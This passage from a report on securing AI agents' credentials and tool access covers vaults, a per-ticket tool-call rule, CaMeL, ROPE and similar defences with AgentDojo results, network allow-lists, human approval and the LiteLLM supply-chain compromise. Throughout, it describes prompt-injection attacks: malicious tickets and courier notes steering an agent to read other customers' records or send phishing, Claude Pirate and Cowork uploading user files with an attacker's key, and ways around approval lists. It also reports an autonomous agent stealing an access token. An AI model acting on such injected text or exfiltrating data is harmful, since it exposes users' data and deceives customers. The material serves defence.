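The FRED failure weakens some of the security evidence. If a connector never works, its key may be absent at other addresses only because the vault wasn't attaching it anywhere. The GitHub tests don't have this weakness, because the same connector had just logged in successfully. They covered two of the services that return what they receive and one unrelated API.

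Kenney and colleagues call the study small and say it is not a certification. They didn't test what happens if a permitted service redirects a request to another address, or if an attacker takes over the permitted service. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts its contents, how it separates customers or whether its audit log is complete. A company has an interest in a good result for its own product, and outsiders have yet to repeat the tests. The researchers did publish the FRED failure, which counts in their favour.

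Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. For a connector with too many permissions, it fell only from 20 to 15, because a vault doesn't change what a key permits. These scores are expert ratings, not measurements. The score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, presumably because an injection does less damage when the agent has no key to reveal. A vault doesn't make a model less likely to follow injected text. They suggest running an established injection benchmark on an agent with a vault, which would replace the expert rating with data.

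### Services that offer only static keys

Much of this seems impossible if a service issues one permanent key per account and supports neither OAuth nor federation. This is common, and only 8.5% of the MCP servers in Astrix's survey used OAuth.

A vault also works with static keys, and may help most with them. Like a gateway, it can identify each caller even though the service receives only one key. The firm also keeps one copy of the key instead of 17, so it can replace a leaked key in one place.

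If the vault's copy has the same 2% chance of leaking in a year as any other copy, the chance that the shared key leaks falls from 29% in the earlier calculation to 2%. A leak would still compromise all 17 integrations, so the expected number compromised per year is 17 × 0.02, or 0.34, the same as with 17 separate keys. The vault's real leak rate could be lower because specialists look after it, or higher because it attracts attackers.

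Some providers also let customers limit their static keys. Anthropic customers can set a new key to expire in as little as three hours, and an organisation can set a maximum lifetime that rules out keys with no expiry. Anthropic and Google both let customers restrict which network addresses can use a key. For the hypothetical firm, an address restriction would stop a stranger who found the key online from using it, but not an intruder on the office network.

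The firm can't give a static key permissions that the service doesn't offer. If the service offers only full-access keys, every request the vault forwards will have full access. The firm would then need its own program in front of the service to refuse unwanted requests. FRED's rejected request shows that services expect static keys in different places, so the firm has to test each connector.

### The malicious ticket with a perfect vault

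Suppose the firm makes all four changes, and the vault has no flaws. Customer 500 sends the malicious ticket again. In the first version of the attack, the agent searches the laptop for the database key and finds nothing, so the attack fails.

In the second version, the agent looks up three other customers' addresses. The vault adds a valid credential to each lookup because the lookups go to the customer database, and the database returns the records. The table compares the two kinds of attack as the firm's changes accumulate.

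| The firm's set-up | What a thief can do with the agent's credential | What a malicious ticket can make the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key | Anything the key permits, until the firm replaces it | Any tool call the key permits |
| Separate identities | The same, but the log shows whose credential it was | The same, but the log shows which agent it was |
| Narrow scope | Read customer records, but not issue refunds | Read customer records, but not issue refunds |
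| One-hour tokens | Read records for an hour at most, unless the thief can renew the token | Read customer records |
| Vault | Nothing, because the agent has no credential to steal | Read customer records |

Of the four changes, only the narrower scope reduces what the misled agent can do. Delegation doesn't help, because the employee named in the token is allowed to see every customer's record.

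A vault also protects only the secrets the firm puts in it. It would not have protected the tokens in the Supabase demonstration or in Cloudflare's support tickets, because a request for the text containing them looks like any other permitted request.

To refuse the three lookups, some program outside the model would have to compare each one with the customer who sent the ticket.

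## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Current models resist most injections but not all, so the hypothetical firm should assume that a malicious ticket will sometimes mislead its agent. Ordinary code outside the model can still control which tool calls run, which need a person's approval first, and what the agent's programs can reach. The wording of a ticket has no effect on this code, because the code never interprets the ticket.

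### A rule for the ticket agent

The firm could put the following check in the program that holds the database key.

```
When a ticket arrives:
    customer     = the account that submitted the ticket
    records_read = 0

For each tool call the agent requests:
    if the call is "look up records":
        refuse if call.customer is not customer
        refuse if records_read + call.count is more than 5
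        add call.count to records_read
        allow

    if the call is "send reply":
        refuse if call.recipient is not the address on file for customer
        allow

    refuse anything else
```

The last line makes the agent's database access read-only, because refunds, edits and deletions all write to the database. The code takes `customer` from the ticket system's login record. If it took the value from the ticket's text, customer 500 could claim to be customer 413.

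Customer 412 asks about a late parcel, and the agent requests that customer's order and delivery records. The code allows the call because it asks for only two records, both belonging to the customer who wrote in. A malicious ticket from customer 500 then leads the agent to request customer 413's record, and the code blocks the call because the record belongs to a different customer. The same ticket also gets the agent to address its reply to a mailbox at another company, and the code blocks the reply because that mailbox isn't the address on file.

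Now suppose couriers can add notes to delivery records, and an attacker with a courier's login writes an instruction in customer 412's record. The agent reads the note and sends customer 412 a reply that asks for a small customs payment and links to the attacker's website. The code allows the call because the recipient is correct, and the customer gets a phishing message from the firm's real address.

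The reply could also leak data. Willison (2026) describes a Microsoft case from May in which an agent's messages could contain images stored on outside websites. When someone opens such a message, their software requests the image, and the request can carry information to the attacker. The firm could prevent this by sending only plain text, and it could allow links only to its own website, but neither measure would block a false sentence containing a telephone number.

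The five-record limit adds little while the customer check works, but it contains the damage if the check fails. Because each ticket starts a new count, an attacker with 100 tickets could still reach 500 records, so the firm would also want a daily limit.

A rule also has to cover a call's arguments, since the tool's name may not show what the call does. SmarterArticles reports that Will Vandevanter of Trail of Bits got past the approval lists of several coding agents in October 2025. The agents could run familiar file-search and version-control commands without asking for approval, but some options of those commands start other programs. Writing a complete rule for a command line is very hard. The ticket agent is easier to restrict because it has two tools with a few arguments each.

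None of this helps if the agent can reach the database by another route. The firm still needs a vault, or some other way to keep the agent from getting the key.

### One model to read, another to act

The ticket rule suits an agent with a single job, but no short rule fits a general assistant, which may have to summarise a report and then pay a bill.

The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a privileged model that plans the work and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, such as a date or a summary, but can't call tools.

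In the firm's case, the privileged model would receive only the employee's standing instructions. It would plan to fetch the customer's delivery record, have the quarantined model draft an answer, and send the draft. An instruction to look up customer 413 would reach only the quarantined model, which has no lookup tool.

Garby and colleagues estimated how much protection this separation provides by itself. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with injection attacks in simulated services. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file access that a plan for the user's task wouldn't contain. For example, if the user has asked for a summary of recent transactions, the plan has no payment step for an attacker to exploit. In the other 47 pairs, the plan might already contain everything the attack needs.

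The separation fails if the plan lets outside text choose the action. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a program that could turn instructions in the file into calls to any of the tools, and the injection worked.

### Tracking where each value came from

An attacker may need to change only one value in a correct plan. If the ticket agent's plan takes the customer number from the ticket's text, the attacker's text may lead the quarantined model to return 413, and the agent then looks up customer 413.

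CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), limits what a misled agent can do by tracking the origin of every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the original design and extends it with checks on a plan before it runs.

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it.
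3. Every value carries a record of the sources it came from and of who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function. The function examines the call, its arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The firm could write one policy that accepts a customer number only from the ticket system's login record, and another that lets a reply contain only data its recipient may read. The first policy would reject the customer number 413 if it came from the ticket's text. If the agent had obtained customer 412's record anyway, the second policy would stop it from sending that record to customer 500.

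This kind of tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a program that starts with a public note saying an account holder is rich and changes the note only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never records that the note depends on the secret balance. The program can then email the note to anyone. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the part that tracks data, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret bit by bit. These are gaps in the guarantee, not reports of thefts. For their own agent, Randori, Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is correct.

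Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, dropped the fixed plan. Their agent reads outside text and chooses its steps as it goes, while code checks the sensitive arguments of any call that changes something or sends data out. Before each task, a separate model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and decides which kinds of source may supply each argument. For most arguments, the values that a rule m admits at step t are

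Adm_t(m) = { v : v occurs whole in some c ∈ C_t(a), with a ∈ A(m) }

A(m) is the set of source types the rule accepts, such as the user's request or an email from a verified sender the user named. C_t(a) is the text the agent has received from source type a so far. v must occur whole, so a trusted mention of notevil.com doesn't allow evil.com.

For the ticket agent, 413 would fail because it appears only in the ticket's text, and rewording the ticket wouldn't change that. ROPE's guarantee depends on the platform identifying sources correctly and on the tools being trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a poisoned MCP tool description.

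TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), checks the agent's code before any of it runs. The agent writes its actions as Scala programs, and the compiler rejects any program that could send protected data to an unapproved place. The model receives asterisks in place of the protected text, which the user can still read. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without the protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked no secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%.

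### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

The share of ordinary tasks an agent still completes matters as much as security, because a defence could score perfectly on security by blocking every action. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) compared several designs on 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 attack cases. It used adaptive attacks, in which a model rewrote each injection over six rounds with only each version's success rate as feedback.

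The table includes two other designs from 2025. Progent uses the user's request to decide which tool calls to permit, and DRIFT compares the agent's actions with an expected plan, partly by asking a model to judge them.

| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4-mini | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
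| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

(The completion figures come from runs without an attack.)

With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but lost more than half of the tasks. With the newer model, the four defences each let through between four and seven of the 389 attacks, a difference too small to rank them after one run each. They differ far more in how many tasks the agent still completes.

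*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, predicts that CaMeL will reduce task completion less as models get better at planning and writing code. The loss shrank from 40 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini to 25 with GPT-5.4-mini. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed the most tasks without a defence, lost 51 points, so better models don't reliably reduce the loss. *ToolFence* (2026), which tests another way of authorising tool calls, reports that CaMeL is also much slower than simple prompts and filters because the model has to write whole programs.

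Tasks that require a change of plan are harder still. In tests that Ma and colleagues ran for the ROPE paper, CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark built around such changes. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of the tasks and let through 0.3% of fixed attacks, while an undefended agent completed 46.7% of the tasks. The AutoDojo paper, by many of the same researchers, reports that ROPE with the same model completed 43.3% and let through 2.1%. Because the two papers' results for the same defence differ this much, a difference of a point or two between defences is weak evidence for choosing one.

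Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL's two parts separately on the banking tasks. Using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in only one of 240 completed runs with GPT-5.2 and four of 382 with MiMo-v2.5. No attack succeeded with the policies on.

On this benchmark, separating the two models provided most of the protection, and the policies caused most of the drawbacks. This is partly because the set of attacks was fixed, and two-thirds of them needed an action that the plan didn't contain. An attacker who knew that only the separation was in place would focus on changing values, which the policies are meant to catch.

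Randori lets a plan specify in advance which outside data to trust, such as a file the user has named. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. With its checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs. This is a higher completion rate than that of CaMeL with policies, but the improvement is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks and the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap.

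TACIT let through one attack in 1,926 AgentDojo trials across two models. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes TACIT's task completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's. That description is generous for one of the models, o4-mini-high, which completed 53% of office tasks with TACIT, compared with CaMeL's published figure of 81%.

### When the true value and the false one share a source

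Ma and colleagues classified all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to its user, such as a recommendation for a hotel the attacker was promoting. In 21, the agent sent harmful text to a recipient the user had chosen, which is also how the phishing reply gets past the ticket rule. In the remaining seven, the user had left the agent to read a sensitive value from text an attacker could write.

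That last group is small, but ROPE makes many legitimate tasks fail in order to prevent more attacks like those. In one test, the user asks the agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appears only in the bill, and anyone who could tamper with the bill could replace the number, so ROPE refuses the payment. Of 96 ordinary tasks that failed after ROPE refused a call, 83 failed for this reason.

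Randori can accept a value from outside data if the plan says so in advance. Both of its failures came from one task, in which the agent had to follow payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. When Garby and colleagues removed the option to trust outside data, the attack failed, but Randori also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

Checking the source can't distinguish an honest bill from an altered one at the same address. Telling them apart requires information from elsewhere, perhaps last month's payment or a list of approved payees. The ticket agent avoids this problem because the firm already has each customer's address, but an agent that paid suppliers' invoices would face it every day.

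### Sandboxes and approved destinations

Rules on tool calls work best when the firm has written the tools. A coding agent that can run arbitrary commands also needs a sandbox, like the ones Huang and colleagues used, to limit the files, programs and network addresses those commands can reach.

The usual control on network access is a list of approved hosts. Claude Code's network sandbox sends all outgoing traffic through a program on the user's machine that blocks any host not on the list, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Aonan Guan, who demonstrated the Comment and Control attacks, found two ways around this filter. But an attacker who can use an approved host doesn't need to bypass the filter.

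Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, demonstrated this in October 2025. Claude could run code in a sandbox whose default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the approved hosts also included Anthropic's API, where customers can upload files.

In the demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. Claude copies the user's last conversation into a file and uploads it to Anthropic with an API key the attacker supplied, so the file arrives in the attacker's account. Each upload can be up to 30 MB. The network filter detects only a connection to an approved host. Claude refused many versions of the instructions before Rehberger found one that worked reliably.

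Anthropic closed the report within an hour, saying that it concerned model safety and was out of scope. Five days later it said that this was a mistake and that such vulnerabilities were in scope. Its documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data out, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Embrace The Red suggests that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

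The same weakness appeared in another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, three months later. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who gives Cowork a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, then uploads a file with a hidden injection. According to Willison (2026), the agent again uploads the user's files to Anthropic's API with the attacker's key.

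MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a later flaw in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, which didn't involve a key. Anthropic had approved the whole of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the tool could therefore fetch pages from an attacker's repository without asking the user. Those requests could leak data, because the choice of address can convey information to somebody who can observe them. OSV rates the flaw as medium severity (6.0 out of 10) and lists versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 as affected.

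A stricter filter could check the host and also the path within the site or the account in use. The table compares these checks on the two Anthropic cases and on the Comment and Control attack on GitHub's Copilot, which published stolen credentials through a pull request.

| What the filter checks | Upload with the attacker's key | Fetch from the attacker's public page | Public post on a site the agent has to use |
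|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Host and path | Allows it if the agent needs the same upload address | Blocks it | Allows it if the agent normally posts there |
| Host and account | Blocks it | Allows it, because no login is necessary | Allows it if the agent uses its own account |

Even with both extra checks, a misled agent can still post publicly. To prevent this, the firm has to restrict the agent's ability to post, for example by letting it only save drafts for a person to publish.

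The stricter checks also need more access to the traffic. A web request's path and key are encrypted, so a filter that reads only the host name can't examine them. The firm would need a proxy that decrypts each request, removes any key the agent has supplied and attaches the firm's own. A vault can also do this if it rejects credentials from the agent. Either way, the firm has added another program that can read everything passing through it.

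### Approval by a person

Human approval is most useful when knowing where a value came from isn't enough to decide whether to allow an action. A person could notice that an electricity bill has an unfamiliar payee, or that a reply to a customer asks for money. But the approval prompt has to show those details. If it shows only "Send reply to customer 412?", the employee will approve the phishing message because the recipient is correct.

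The prompt should contain the full text and the exact recipient, both copied from the tool call by ordinary software. A summary by the model isn't safe, because an injection that produced the call could also have influenced the summary. A system that tracks where each value came from can show that too. For the electricity bill, the prompt could show the new account number next to last month's, with a note that the new one appears only in the downloaded bill. Most people couldn't tell from the new number alone whether it was genuine.

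Sometimes no approval prompt appears. The Hugging Face flaw worked because the host was already approved. SmarterArticles also reports a flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed, that let harmful content inside a permitted command run without approval.

Too many approval prompts also take up employees' time. Suppose the ticket agent handles 200 tickets a day and makes three tool calls for each. Asking about every call would produce 600 prompts, and at ten seconds each, an employee would spend 100 minutes a day approving mostly harmless lookups. If code automatically allowed or blocked lookups and ordinary replies, and the employee reviewed only, say, five refunds, careful checking would take about a minute.

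Most of the evidence that people stop reading such prompts is indirect, such as the ironPeak writer's half-second glances and the standing approvals that Apiiro found on GitHub. Measuring this properly would take an experiment that hides a few harmful requests among a realistic number of ordinary ones.

Even a low rate of careless approval would matter, because an attacker can try again. If an employee approved one request in ten without reading it, and each of the attacker's tickets produced one harmful request, the attacker would have a 52% chance of success after seven tickets (1 − 0.9^7). Alerting someone to each refusal would lower that chance, because the firm could block the account after the second or third attempt.

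## Finding, approving and routing integrations

The ticket rule applies only to the agent the firm wrote it for. If an employee has connected another agent to the same customer database, that agent's requests never reach the code that would block them. So the firm has to find out which agents are already connected, then route as many of their requests as possible through a point where it can enforce its rules.

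### Five ways to search

Suppose the firm has two more integrations that its security team doesn't know about. One is the half-price router an employee signed up for. The other is a web-based meeting assistant that somebody connected to the company mailbox through OAuth.

Administrators of company mail and document systems can usually list the outside applications that staff have connected and the permissions each one has. Vercel would probably have found its employee's "Allow All" grant to Context.ai on such a list. These lists don't include API keys, though. Each service also keeps its own list, so the mail system's list won't include applications connected to the code host.

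Model providers and many other services also let an administrator list the organisation's keys. The list has one row per key, even when several programs share that key, and it omits keys from employees' private accounts.

Device inspection looks for agent programs and configuration files on laptops and servers. Canale and Soulis built a detector of this kind, but it missed MCP servers declared inside project folders. Device inspection also can't reach an employee's home computer or an agent that runs on a supplier's machines.

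A secret scan searches code, shared drives and configuration files for keys. It may find keys that no working program uses, and it may miss integrations that use OAuth, because these don't always leave a key.

Billing records can reveal a supplier that nobody mentioned to the IT department, but they don't show free tools or AI features inside software the firm already pays for. They may not show theft either. At METR, for example, the stolen usage came out of donated credits.

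| Search | Ticket agent on 12 laptops | Billing script on the office server | Half-price router | Meeting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth grants | No | No | No | Yes |
| Provider's key list | One row for the shared key | Same row, if it calls the model | No | No |
| Device inspection | Yes | Only if it covers servers and recognises scripts | Yes, from the address in the agent's settings | Probably not |
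| Secret scan | Yes | Yes, if the key is in a file | Yes, if it recognises the router's keys | No |
| Billing records | The provider, but not the agent | The provider, if it calls the model | Only if the employee claimed the cost | Only if the firm pays |

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Say a larger company finds 30 integrations by inspecting devices and 20 by checking keys and grants, with 12 on both lists. The second search found 12 of the 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the company's integrations, the total is about

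30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two searches found 38 different integrations, and the overlap between them suggests that about 12 more are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the searches are independent, but conspicuous integrations are easier to find by either search, so the estimate is probably too low. It also excludes integrations that neither search could detect.

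### The inventory record

ABT Labs proposes a registry entry for every agent. It contains an identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive, an operating mode, a risk tier, the permitted systems, actions and MCP servers, and a status such as "suspended". An agent without an entry gets no credentials. For the ticket agent, the firm could adapt the idea like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Active |
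| Owner and deputy | Two named people in customer support |
| Purpose | Answer questions about late parcels |
| Who can start it | Twelve named employees |
| Credentials | The name and vault location of each key, never the key itself |
| Permitted actions | Read the records of the customer who wrote in, and reply to the address on file |
| Text from outsiders | Customers' tickets and couriers' delivery notes |
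| Tools and route | Tool versions, the model provider and any router or gateway |
| Logs | Where they are, how long the firm keeps them and who gets the alerts |
| How to switch it off | Revoke its credential, then answer tickets by hand |
| Reviews | Date of the last one, the permissions it accepted and the date of the next |

An ordinary software inventory wouldn't have the row on text from outsiders. The row is included because a reviewer who thought only of tickets would miss the couriers' notes. The phishing attack was in those notes, so the ticket rule didn't stop it.

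Agent registries go out of date quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are running. Any running agent missing from the registry needs to be assigned an owner or shut down. Entries for agents that are not running are easier to overlook, but their credentials may still work.

Beyond new data, actions or destinations, these events should reopen a review:

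- The owner leaves or changes jobs.
- Outsiders gain a new way to write something the agent reads.
- A tool's version or description changes.
- The agent's requests start going through a different provider or router.
- A supplier reports a break-in.
- The review date passes.

Software can detect some of these. For example, it can store a hash of each approved tool description and disable the tool if the hash changes. This would have caught the "random fact" tool, whose description changed after its user had approved it.

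The Australian Signals Directorate uses a hypothetical procurement agent to show the risk of reviewing access only once. An organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually begin to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking every action.

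### Blocking tools or offering a quicker route

The same guidance would deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. That rule is simple to enforce, and nobody has to judge whether an unknown agent is harmless.

Critics of blocking reply that people will work around it. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* describes the temptation to give an agent a credential that some other program already has: "It works today, and nobody has to open a ticket." It also cites a Postman survey in which about three in ten organisations let agents share credentials with other programs. Many employees will copy an existing key if that takes three minutes and approval takes three weeks.

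It is harder to show whether bans push people to personal accounts. In the global study that Canale and Soulis cite, many people admitted breaking their organisation's AI policies or hiding their use, but those admissions don't show that a ban caused either. Some people may hide their use because they fear looking lazy. A better test would introduce a ban in some offices and not in others, then measure use on private phones as well as company systems. Company logs alone can't distinguish people who stop using AI services from those who switch to their phones, since logged traffic falls in both cases.

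A firm can restrict integrations more effectively than it can ban chatbots. An employee can easily evade a chatbot ban by retyping a customer's complaint on a phone, but an integration has to connect to a system the firm controls. If the mail system accepts only applications that an administrator has approved, a personal AI account can't connect to the mailbox. The employee could still forward messages by hand or use an API key they already have, so this restriction works best once the firm has revoked the shared keys.

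The firm can block unknown connections at its own services and still approve integrations quickly. It might approve read-only access to public or harmless data the same day, and keep the slower review for agents that read customers' records or change anything.

### Advice, drafts and binding duties

Most official guidance on agents is voluntary. The Australian document from May 2026, written with agencies including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is among the most complete. It recommends a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, credentials that expire when the job is done, an approved list of tools and versions, and logs the agent can't write to. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

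It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The ticket agent may not meet that standard, since it reads customers' addresses. The firm may reasonably decide that the ticket rule reduces the risk enough, but it should record that decision and who made it.

The US standards institute, NIST, is still at the drafting stage, and none of the documents described here obliges a company to do anything. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. An August post from NIST, based on public comments, described many of the difficulties as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*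 (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments open until 18 December.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, also voluntary, ranging from technical preparation to notifying the government and the public. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. If a malicious ticket led the firm's agent to reveal customer 413's address, that would be an ordinary security incident but not a control incident.

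*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports the most recent advice, from 3 December. After intrusions in government and critical infrastructure, CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorization.

For a firm like this one, the binding duties come mainly from general law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, and to have a contract with any company that processes the data for them. An employee who sends customers' tickets through an unknown router could put the firm in breach of both duties. Voluntary guidance can still matter, because a regulator may consult it when judging which measures were appropriate, and a customer can require it in a contract.

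CISA can also issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies. Since 2021, one directive has required them to fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. Private companies can treat the catalogue as advice.

### How a gateway handles a model request

The gateway described earlier, in the discussion of audit trails, held the customer-database key, identified each caller by its own credential and logged each call. It can do the same with the model key if the 17 callers send their model requests to it instead of to the provider. It can also limit which models each caller may use, how many requests it may make per minute and how much it may spend per day. Its log can record the model and cost of each request, along with the text or a hash of it if the firm has chosen to keep that.

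Separate spending limits are useful because most callers need only a small budget. The thief who took METR's key used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks. If a script's credential had a cap of $50 a day, a thief could spend at most $1,050 in the same period. A cap on a key that all 17 callers share would have to cover their combined spending, so a thief could spend whatever the callers left unused.

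A gateway can also check tool calls and refuse tools that aren't on the approved list. It could run the ticket rule too, if the ticket system passed it the customer's identity. It can't check a local tool reading a file on a laptop, because that never crosses the network. Callers can bypass the gateway if they have another route to the database or the provider, so the firm should set the database to accept connections only from the gateway, and restrict its provider keys to the gateway's address where the provider allows this.

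The main objection to a gateway is that it collects secrets in one place. By the earlier leak calculation, moving the shared database key into a gateway reduces the expected damage if the gateway's yearly chance of leaking is below 29%, which is easy to achieve. To do better than 17 separate keys, the gateway, like a vault, needs a yearly chance below 2%. A real gateway would also hold keys for several services, so each leak would do more damage.

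A separate finding in August 2026 involved misuse of gateway administrator access, so the firm should protect administrator logins as carefully as the API keys.

### The LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. They were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes, until PyPI quarantined them. The added code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and environment variables, and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the added code in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

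Anyone who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version could have received one of these. LiteLLM advised users to check every installation up to 16:00 UTC. Some people had it without choosing to install it, because an agent framework or MCP server could install it automatically.

Four groups were unaffected: customers of LiteLLM Cloud, users of the project's official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the gateway with its parts locked to specific versions), people who installed from the GitHub source code, and people who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier.

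Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* says that services holding many API keys and cloud credentials become high-value targets. That is true, but the case supports it less directly than the title suggests. The malicious packages did not affect companies that ran the LiteLLM gateway from its official image, but they might have stolen keys from companies that had never heard of LiteLLM. The clearest practical lesson is to pin the version of every package on a machine that holds secrets.

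SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. In late February, an autonomous agent stole a powerful access token from the Trivy project. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen the new ones. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy, which exposed a token for publishing on PyPI. Accounts first differed on whether the build itself released the bad versions or the attacker uploaded them directly. PyPI's security advisory describes a token theft followed by an upload, which matches LiteLLM's own account.

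SOCRadar reports that a bug in the malicious code made it start so many processes that machines crashed, and engineers discovered the attack by tracing the crashes to the package.

In August, the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the wider campaign had potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations, based on about 434,000 files that it believed the attackers had captured. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* describes the 434,000 as potentially exposed build pipelines, but the company told The Hacker News that the figure counts files and thefts of data, with no check for duplicates. The 2,500 figure isn't a count of victims, because a high-confidence match shows that a file came from an organisation's systems, not that anyone used a stolen credential.

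Most of this exposure didn't come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) already appeared before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out. SOCRadar's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day works out at about 94,000 in the 40 minutes on PyPI, and some of those would have been older versions. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands of installations SOCRadar suggests.

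The campaign caused harm. The EU's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 GB of compressed data. The company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. Some of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months later, according to TechRadar.

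Restricting the affected machines to a list of approved network destinations would have blocked the upload to the attackers' address. But SOCRadar found that when the upload failed, the code created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen data there. A machine that builds software usually has to reach GitHub, so a network filter would have had to check more than the host name to stop this.

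### Replacing the shared database key

The firm can now retire the database key that its 17 callers share. If nobody has stolen it, this order avoids stopping work:

1. **Inventory.** List the callers from the searches described earlier and from the database log. The log should cover at least a full month, so that it includes the script that sends monthly invoices.
2. **Issue new identities.** Give each caller its own gateway credential, and give the gateway a new database key. The old key keeps working for now.
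3. **Move the callers.** Switch them one at a time and check that each completes a real task. Then delete the old key from that caller's files, because some programs will silently keep using it.
4. **Watch for remaining use.** Look for the old key in the database log.
5. **Revoke the old key.**
6. **Test that it fails.**

During step 3, the firm can make the old key less dangerous by removing permissions as callers stop using it. For example, once the script that issues refunds has moved off the old key, that key no longer needs permission to issue refunds.

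The old key's log also becomes more useful as callers stop using it. At the start, a request with the old key could have come from any of the 17 callers. When 16 have moved, it came from the last script, a program missing from the inventory or a thief. When all 17 have moved, every further request needs an explanation. A month without requests is good evidence that nothing else depends on the key, but a script that runs once a year could still need it. If the database lets the firm suspend a key, the firm can switch the old one off for an hour on a quiet morning and see what breaks.

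If somebody has stolen the key, this order is too slow, and the firm should revoke the key first and accept the interruption. If it can't do that, it should at least cut the key's permissions and restrict it to known addresses while callers switch to a new one. It should also create the new credentials on a machine the intruder can't read, since Aqua's intruder may have seen the replacement credentials as they appeared.

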